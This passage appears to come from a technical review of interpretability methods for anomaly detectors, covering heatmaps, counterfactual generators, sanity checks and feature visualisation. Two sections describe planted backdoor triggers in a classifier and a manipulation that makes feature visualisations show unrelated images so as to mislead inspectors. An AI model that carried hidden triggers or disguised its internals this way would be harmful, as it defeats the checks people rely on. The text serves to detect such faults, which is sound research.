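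Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues later tested their diagnosis of a detector by changing the feature they suspected. Their paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), was published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). The detector compares an image's pixels with those of the nearest training images. Its ordinary heatmaps looked mostly sound, with the strongest colours on the real defects and a weaker contribution from the background. The researchers then split the score by spatial frequency as well as by position, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from very fine detail.

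If that was right, removing the fine detail should lower every score and let defects through. The team switched to a shrinking method that smooths the photographs slightly. The share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares patches by their features, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur at the input brought both detectors' F1 scores back above 0.9.

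This is the most convincing of the heatmap studies, because it predicted a failure and then produced it. It also shows that a heatmap can easily miss a fault like this one, because the fine detail was spread thinly across the whole image and no single region looked wrong.

### Training a generator to repair anomalies

Colour can be as hard to locate as fine detail, and it was one of the reasons why Liznerski and colleagues turned to counterfactuals. *Reimagining Anomalies* describes a generator that takes an image, a target anomaly score and a "concept" number, and returns a changed image. Training combines five losses:

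1. **Realism.** The generator has to fool a discriminator, as in any GAN.
2. **Target score.** The detector's score for the new image should match the target.
3. **Reconstruction.** When the target equals the image's present score, the generator should return the image unchanged.
4. **Reversal.** Changing an image and then asking for its original score should bring back the original image.
5. **Distinct concepts.** A small classifier should be able to tell from the images before and after which concept number the generator received.

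Only the target-score loss involves the detector. Its gradient passes through the fixed detector into the generator's weights, as in the method of Alkhouri and colleagues. The reconstruction and reversal losses keep the changes small, and the last loss forces the generator to find more than one way to make an anomaly acceptable.

The generator was trained on three target scores, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is perfectly normal. The evaluation uses 0, so its counterfactuals are meant to lie well inside the accepted region instead of at its boundary. Each combination of detector and normal class needs its own generator. The team tested an ordinary classifier and a hypersphere classifier, both with outlier exposure, and Deep SVDD without it.

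### Coloured digits

The clearest demonstration uses handwritten digits in seven colours. The normal class consists of all red digits and the digit one in any colour. A green seven is therefore an anomaly, but it would become normal if it turned red or lost its horizontal bar.

FCDD's heatmap highlighted the bar of a seven and the loop of a nine, which distinguish them from a one, but nothing in the map indicated that the colour was wrong. The generator turned the anomalies into ones when given one concept number and coloured them red when given the other. The comparison isn't exact, because the heatmaps came from an FCDD model and the counterfactuals from a different detector. But a wrong colour covers the entire digit, so even a perfect heatmap could only highlight the digit and leave the viewer to guess why.

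Other examples were similarly easy to interpret. When speed-limit signs were the normal class, a sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit became an ordinary 80 km/h sign. When ships were the normal class, other objects became ships of the same colour, and the two concepts differed mainly in the background. The hypersphere classifier's counterfactuals made more unnecessary changes, sometimes altering both the colour and the shape of a digit when changing one would have been enough.

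Liznerski's team then trained a deliberately flawed classifier to separate the same normal digits from blue anomalies only. Its AUC on anomalies of every colour was 75%, compared with 98% for the classifier trained with outlier exposure. The counterfactuals for a blue zero still looked roughly normal, but those for a cyan five or a yellow eight did not. The team concluded that the classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

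The conclusion is surely correct, but the images added less to it than the paper suggests. The researchers had built the fault in, and it was already visible in the AUC. A developer also needs a yellow eight to make a counterfactual of one, and could just check its score instead. If a blue zero had turned green, that would have been a real discovery, because a developer could have made it with the blue anomalies alone. But nothing in particular would have led the generator to produce green, since the detector accepted red just as readily and red was more common among normal zeros.

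### How normal the counterfactuals are

*Reimagining Anomalies* also tests its images numerically. The table gives the averages for tests with a single normal class. The first column of figures is the AUC when the detector's own score is used to tell counterfactuals from real normal images, so 50% is ideal. The next two are AUCs for telling normal test images from anomalies, first after training on real normal images, then after training on counterfactuals instead. The last is the FID between counterfactuals and normal images, as a percentage of the FID between anomalies and normal images.

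| Data and detector | Counterfactual or normal | Trained on real images | Trained on counterfactuals | Relative FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier | 47.5% | 96.0% | 59.0% | 116% |
| CIFAR-10, hypersphere | 49.9% | 95.9% | 54.8% | 300% |
| CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD | 54.6% | 55.4% | 50.8% | 116% |
| Digits, classifier | 72.0% | 97.7% | 91.3% | 43% |
| Digits, hypersphere | 80.8% | 97.6% | 85.6% | 68% |
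| Digits, Deep SVDD | 75.2% | 78.8% | 46.2% | 100% |

On photographs, the detector couldn't distinguish the counterfactuals from normal images, yet a new classifier trained on them did only a little better than chance. On digits, the detector still scored the counterfactuals as somewhat anomalous, but they made good training data. The detector's score is therefore a poor guide to whether an image belongs to the normal class. This isn't surprising, since the generator was trained to produce images that the detector scores as normal.

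The paper takes any result well above 50% as a sign that the counterfactuals are viable normal images. That is generous for 59.0%, but even a detector trained on ideal counterfactuals would lose some accuracy. A counterfactual is supposed to keep as much of the anomaly as it can, so a ship made from a frog may keep the frog's green, and a detector trained on such ships will learn that green is normal. The test made this effect especially strong, because the team made the counterfactuals from the same anomalies that the new detector then had to reject.

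This is probably not the full explanation, because the same procedure worked on digits and traffic signs, where retraining reached 90.1%, although photographs do have more to carry over, such as texture and background. The generator may also leave traces in its images. The new classifier learned to separate counterfactuals from the real photographs used for outlier exposure, and it could have done so by detecting those traces. All the test images are real, so the traces would be absent and the classifier would have nothing to base its decisions on.

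The third possibility, that the original detector accepts images that aren't normal, is the one that matters for finding faults. The results for single classes give this some support. For birds, cats, deer and dogs, the detector mostly scored the counterfactuals as *more* normal than real photographs of the class, with AUCs between 30% and 42%, and retraining on them gave only 53% to 57%. For cars, horses, ships and trucks, the detector's AUCs were between 54% and 62%, and retraining gave 56% to 72%. If an image scores as more normal than most real photographs of cats but is of little use for training a cat detector, its score probably reflects a fault in the original detector. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only ten classes and the detector was weaker on cats and birds to begin with.

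Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Making the counterfactuals from one set of anomalies and testing on another would show how much the leftover features matter. Passing real normal images through the generator with no change specified, and training on the results, would show how much harm the generator's traces do.

The realism figures are also less encouraging than the paper suggests. The classifier's 116% is an average over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The figure for aeroplanes was 148%, so by this measure the generated "aeroplanes" were further from real ones than the original anomalies were. The figure for ships was better, at 93%. The paper calls 50% to 100% a reasonable target, and the hypersphere classifier's 300% is far above that range.

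### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD gave the worst counterfactuals. Many were copies of the anomaly, and on coloured digits they often worked for one concept but not the other. Liznerski and colleagues explain that Deep SVDD already gives many anomalies a low score, so the generator can leave them unchanged.

The scores on CIFAR-10 support this, since anomalies and normal images had the same average to two decimal places, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the classifier with outlier exposure, the averages differed by 0.75. An unchanged frog therefore correctly shows what a model trained on ships would accept. Unchanged anomalies also explain why a Deep SVDD model retrained on counterfactual digits did worse than guessing, because its "normal" data consisted largely of anomalies.

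This was a weak version of the method. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 55%, compared with about 65% in the original paper, and Liznerski's team had altered the loss to keep the scores between 0 and 1. Still, without the score of an unchanged image, a viewer can't tell whether the detector accepts the anomaly or the generator failed to learn.

In *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, Cao, Dang and Vo (2026) point out that Deep SVDD's usual thresholds come with no guarantee about false alarms, and they add a statistical test for each rejected input. Without such a test, a developer may spend time on a counterfactual for a normal image that was wrongly rejected.

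### Pixels, autoencoders and diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also repair anomalies. *AR-Pro* (2024) guides a diffusion model with formal requirements, for example that the repair must have a lower anomaly score than the original. The method needs a detector whose score is a sum over parts of the input, as FCDD's is. Its repairs met the requirements better than those of an unguided diffusion model, but this is a modest test because the same requirements had guided the repairs.

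In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) make a more useful comparison between following the gradient in the pixels and following it in a generator's latent code. Their "competency" score multiplies a classifier's confidence by the estimated probability that the image resembles the training data. The second factor comes from an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so it works like a one-class model, although the full score doesn't. They collected 600 low-scoring pictures of German speed limit signs. Some were too bright, noisy or pixelated, and others showed a 20 km/h limit that the training data didn't include.

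One method changed the pixels by gradient descent, with a penalty for visible differences. Another changed the autoencoder's code and decoded the result. A third, included for comparison, passed each picture through the autoencoder once, without a gradient.

| Images | Reached a high score | Visible change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0% | 0.00 | 29.8 |
| Gradient in the pixels | 98.3% | 0.01 | 83.6 |
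| Autoencoder only | 74.7% | 0.49 | 8.7 |
| Gradient in the code | 100% | 0.47 | 8.5 |

The pixel method almost always succeeded, with changes that were tiny by a standard measure of visual similarity, but the results were less realistic than the faulty originals. Working in the autoencoder's code produced realistic signs, but almost all of that realism came from the autoencoder, since a single pass through it gave nearly the same realism. The gradient mainly added the last quarter of the successes. A second dataset, of simulated lunar terrain, showed the same pattern, with an FID of 2.63 for the autoencoder alone and 2.61 with the gradient.

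Pohland and Tomlin asked multimodal language models why a picture had scored badly. The answers were much more accurate when the models also received a realistic counterfactual made with the autoencoder. For example, the noise in a picture of a sign is obvious next to a clean version. The pixel images showed that a barely visible change was enough to turn a low score into a high one, which a realistic picture would have hidden.

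## Where generated images mislead or miss failures

### Did the model or the prior draw it?

Pohland and Tomlin's clean traffic signs looked realistic mostly because of the autoencoder, and any strong image prior can mislead in the same way. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that when a trained generator makes the picture, it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs of screws will draw a thread even if the one-class model would also have accepted a screw without one.

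A weaker prior adds fewer details of its own but removes less of the noise that plain gradient ascent produces. Tagade and Rumbelow chose a weak prior for their entry in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) to avoid details that look sensible but that the network may never have learned. They optimised the pixels directly, with only light smoothing and random transformations. They acknowledge that a stronger prior could make the pictures easier to recognise. Making a picture easier to read can therefore also make it less reliable as evidence of what the model has learned.

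One check is to keep the prior and replace the network's weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised all the weights, or one layer at a time, and compared the new map with the original. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. For a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient map changes when the weights do.

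The test also applies to generated images. A developer would run the same search, with the same prior and starting image, on an untrained copy of the one-class model. The copy's scores will be on a different scale, so the developer has to reset its threshold to reject the same share of normal images as the trained model does. If both searches produce a screw with a clean thread, the thread came from the prior.

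Even if the images differ, the trained model's image may not show anything it has learned. The test's outcome also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did, although its pictures had hardly changed between classes in Nie's experiments.

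A better control is a trained network that lacks only the suspected fault. Two of the competition's entries compared a network containing planted faults with an ordinary one and looked for features that affected only the first. The developer of a one-class model rarely has a faultless copy, but could remove the suspected feature, such as a factory logo in the corner, from the photographs, train a second model on them, and generate images from both models using the same prior.

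Görgün and colleagues guide the image with real photographs instead of a generator. Their method changes the pixels until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as those for real images of the class. It pairs the two sets of activations by rank. If a channel's activations are 3, 1 and 2, and the reference values are 10, 30 and 20, the targets become 30, 10 and 20. Repeated patterns become less likely because they would activate a channel in too many places. For a ResNet-50 classifier, CLIP assigned 66.6% of the resulting images to the intended class, compared with 12.9% for MACO, a leading earlier method, and 69.1% for real photographs.

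But the reference photographs are also a prior. For a one-class model, they would have to be normal images, so the method would steer the search away from the strange images that the model wrongly accepts. The method is probably better suited to showing what a model has learned about screws than to finding what else the model mistakes for screws.

### Accepted regions that the search never reaches

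A gradient search goes downhill from wherever it starts, so it can miss a whole region of accepted inputs. Take a one-class model with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two features, $|x|$ and $y$. A ReLU network can compute both without biases, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. The normal data cluster around the point $(4, 0)$, which gives the features $(4, 0)$, so the anomaly score is

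$$s = (|x|-4)^2 + y^2.$$

With a threshold of 1, the model correctly accepts a disc of radius 1 around $(4, 0)$. It also accepts a disc of the same size around $(-4, 0)$, where there are no training data. The table shows where searches with small steps cross the threshold.

| Starting point | Score at the start | Boundary example | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0), a normal point | 0.25 | (5, 0) | Around the data |
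| (8, −3) | 25 | (4.8, −0.6) | Around the data |
| (1, 4) | 25 | (3.4, 0.8) | Around the data |
| (−1, 4) | 25 | (−3.4, 0.8) | Far from the data |

The last two starting points are close together and have the same score, but their searches end in different discs. If all the known anomalies have a positive $x$, the model's AUC can be perfect, and no search that starts from them or from the normal data will find the second disc. A grid of starting points would find it here, but not in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

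Trained autoencoders can reconstruct points far from their training data well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, studied autoencoders that use reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Suppose all the normal points lie on the diagonal between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. A linear autoencoder that compresses each point to one number can store its position along the diagonal, and it then reconstructs $(100, 100)$ as perfectly as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Bouman and Heskes prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder gives a score of zero to some points arbitrarily far from the training data. Small ReLU networks trained on two-dimensional data had a similar fault, and one reconstructed an area well outside the data better than much of the area that the normal points occupied.

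They found the same problem with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on fours, fives and sevens compressed each image to only two numbers, so they could plot the error for every code. One low-error area was away from the codes of all the training images. An image decoded from it looked like none of the three digits, but its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Such areas didn't appear for every choice of digits or random initialisation. Some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after another, so the final model needs to be searched even if an earlier version already has been.

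Ordinary ReLU classifiers have a related weakness. They almost always become highly confident far from their training data, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed. Deep SVDD has some protection because its score rises whenever the features move away from the centre. But its CIFAR-10 network has only 128 features for 3,072 inputs, so around almost any image there are at least 2,944 independent directions in which a small change leaves every feature the same. The limited range of pixel values restricts how far such a change can go, but the image may still stop looking normal.

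The obvious remedy is to start from many places, including noise and unrelated photographs. Bouman and Heskes suggest starting from an autoencoder's codes and using gradient descent when there are too many dimensions to plot. It can also help to train the classifier to be less confident far from the data, as Hein and colleagues did with a method similar to adversarial training. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high far from the data. Both methods are for ordinary classifiers, and a guarantee about very distant points wouldn't rule out an accepted region at a moderate distance, like the second disc.

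### Is an accepted image a failure?

Researchers can't tell from the training data alone whether a one-class model was right to accept a generated image, whereas they can check a cat classifier's mistake about a dog against the dog's label. Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on zeros and ones, and found two low-error areas with few training images. The first area produced a mixture of a zero and a one, which they counted as an anomaly. The second produced a one drawn on a diagonal, which is unusual, but they considered it normal. The scores didn't distinguish these cases, so the researchers had to use what they knew about digits.

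Most people would agree with them about digits, but screws are harder. A slight discoloration might be harmless on a screw meant for furniture but a reason to reject one meant for an aircraft. A developer can make the judgement less arbitrary by writing down the acceptable variations before looking at any generated images. Several people could then judge those images mixed in with real normal ones, without knowing which are which. Even so, a judge might reject an image because of a checkerboard artefact rather than a defect in the screw.

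A search for a boundary example can also end at an adversarial example, which leaves no visible difference to judge. If a change too small to see makes the model reject a good screw, the model is fragile. But the change usually looks like noise, so it doesn't point to a feature a person could name, such as the thread or a patch of rust. It also doesn't show whether the model would miss a real defect.

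Even a recognisable picture may mislead. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a generated image may affect a network through a hidden pattern instead of the feature that people see in it. If the search adds what looks like a fork, one can check whether forks affect the scores by pasting a photograph of a real one into other images. Kauffmann and colleagues tested their suspicion about fine detail in a similar way. Such a test needs a specific suspicion, and a change that people can't see doesn't suggest one.

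### Images unrelated to a model's normal behaviour

Feature visualisation is the use of input optimisation to show what a unit inside a network responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a trained classifier so that the resulting visualisations had nothing to do with how it processed photographs. One altered unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a donut.

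The alteration uses a small extra classifier to distinguish photographs from images being optimised. This is easy because the optimisation starts from noise. For a photograph, the extra classifier lets the signal from a feather unit through and blocks the signal from a donut unit. For an image being optimised, it does the reverse, so the gradient comes only from the donut unit. The extra classifier was right 99.5% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small modification made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

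A second method, which doesn't need the extra classifier, adds units that are inactive for natural images and respond only to the much stronger activations that optimisation produces. After this modification, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

A dishonest supplier might be able to disguise a one-class model in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone would do this, and they present the manipulation mainly as a proof of concept, so they also examined an unaltered classifier, Inception-V1. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through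 the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a "cat" visualisation were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph would be.

The check covered one network and one visualisation method, but it is easy to repeat. For a one-class model, it would compare a generated image that the model accepts with normal photographs, layer by layer. Deep SVDD's earlier layers matter more here, because the search forces the last layer's features to be near the centre, which makes them uninformative. *VITAL* would presumably do well on this check, but it matches activations by design, so a good result would be weaker evidence.

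Geirhos and colleagues back up these experiments with a theoretical result. If someone knows where a function $f$ has its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, they can guess the midpoint between the two values for every other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can use this information to guarantee a smaller error, or even to tell reliably whether $f(x)$ is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

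Two simple functions on the unit square show why:

$$f(x,y) = 0.9x + 0.1y, \qquad g(x,y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both have their lowest value, 0, at $(0,0)$ and their highest, 1, at $(1,1)$, so perfect visualisations of the two would be identical. But at $(1,0)$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. Among the kinds of function in the paper's overview, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input were fully predictable from their extremes.

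The theorem rules out predicting a whole function from its extremes, but a single image can be enough to find a failure. A boundary example shows only that one image has a particular score, which a forward pass can confirm. If the model accepts something that is plainly not a screw, it has made a mistake, even if it processes photographs of screws quite differently. The image can't show how the model treats other inputs, or whether a factory camera would ever record anything like it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas about a network, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

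### Finding planted faults

To test whether generated images help people find faults, Casper and colleagues planted 12 known faults, called *trojans*, in a ResNet-50 classifier. Each trojan made the network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appeared. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as jaguar fur, and the other four were ordinary objects. A fork, for example, often made the network answer "cicada".

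They then used nine methods to generate images that might reveal the triggers. People saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people took the test for each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. Combining all the methods did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also gave 16 heatmap methods an unfair advantage by testing them on images that already contained a patch trigger, but most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

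The test may be easier than finding a real fault. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted faults especially strongly, and the participants had a list of possible answers. Someone inspecting a one-class model has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a fault.

The 2024 competition used the same network. Yun and colleagues set a new record on the multiple-choice test by fine-tuning a GAN generator to produce patches that fool the network. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

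| Method | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from the fine-tuned GAN generator | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words, with no images | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised with a weak prior | 3 |
| FEUD | Captions and images refined by a diffusion model | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Patches cut from real photographs | 1 |

Both methods that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to show how much this helped, but the result fits the idea that the comparison matters more than the choice of prior. Tagade and Rumbelow, who used Prototype Generation, reported that strong natural features of the target class tended to hide subtler ones, including the trojans. The same could happen with a one-class model if the gradient keeps adding screw features while a faint spurious feature stays hidden.

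By the end of the competition, at least one method could reveal each of the patches and objects, but the styles were still hard to reveal. This is worrying for one-class models because the fine detail that misled Kauffmann's detector was, like a style, spread across the whole image.

### Generated images compared with real ones

One can also search a dataset for photographs that strongly activate a unit, instead of generating an image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw examples of what activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with generated examples and 92% with real ones, and they gave correct answers almost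 four seconds faster with real ones. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. With only one example, participants were right 65% of the time for generated images and 73% for real ones.

In a 2021 experiment, generated images had no clear advantage over real photographs or other kinds of example in helping people separate what activates a unit from what usually appears beside it, such as a dog's eye from its face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed 323 people recruited online two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which version would activate the unit more. People were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with generated images, and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of example.

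These experiments used one network, but the result holds more widely. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Real photographs were more helpful than generated images for every network. Robust training made the generated images substantially more useful, as expected from its effect on gradients, but real photographs still helped far more.

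The percentages need some caution. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out what the unit did *not* respond to. Relative to these baselines, the vision transformer was easier to understand than the ResNet-50, reversing the earlier ranking. Comparisons between networks are therefore less reliable, but this effect seems unlikely to explain the advantage of real photographs, which appeared in every network.

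Colin's team replaced the choice with two other tasks. People either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence in the description. Among six vision transformers, people were most confident describing DINOv2's features but scored lowest at clicking in the right place for them, 71 compared with 86 for the best network. People's confidence that they understand a picture is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

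Better ways of generating images do help. In a test of MACO with 174 people, the visualisation method significantly affected how often they correctly predicted a network's response (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). In a study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people described *VITAL*'s images more accurately than those from earlier methods. But the description task compared generated images only with each other, so it doesn't overturn the result for real photographs.

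Researchers still use generated images to look for spurious features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied simple classifiers that detect concepts, such as "horse", from a network's activations. They trained some of these with no examples of the concept, using only images that another classifier had mistaken for it. Across 148 concepts, these classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for those trained normally. Accuracy alone could hardly reveal the fault, so the researchers used feature visualisation and a new method that locates the concept in an image. The situation is similar for a one-class model whose AUC looks good.

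None of these human studies used a one-class model, so their comparison of generated images with real photographs may not apply to one. Borowski's participants predicted how a unit would respond to ordinary photographs, and they had plenty of similar photographs to learn from. The developer of a one-class model has few or no photographs of the things the model might wrongly accept. Casper and colleagues argue for generated images because a dataset can reveal only failures that involve features it already contains.

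Their SNAFUE method combines the two approaches. It generates an image that fools the network, then searches a collection of real photographs for patches with similar features and tests whether those fool the network too. SNAFUE was among the best methods in the 2023 test, but a year later it found only one of the four secret triggers. With a one-class model, the developer would take a generated image that the model accepts and search a large set of unrelated photographs for similar features. If the model also accepts a photograph of a nail, the developer has found a failure without interpreting a synthetic picture.
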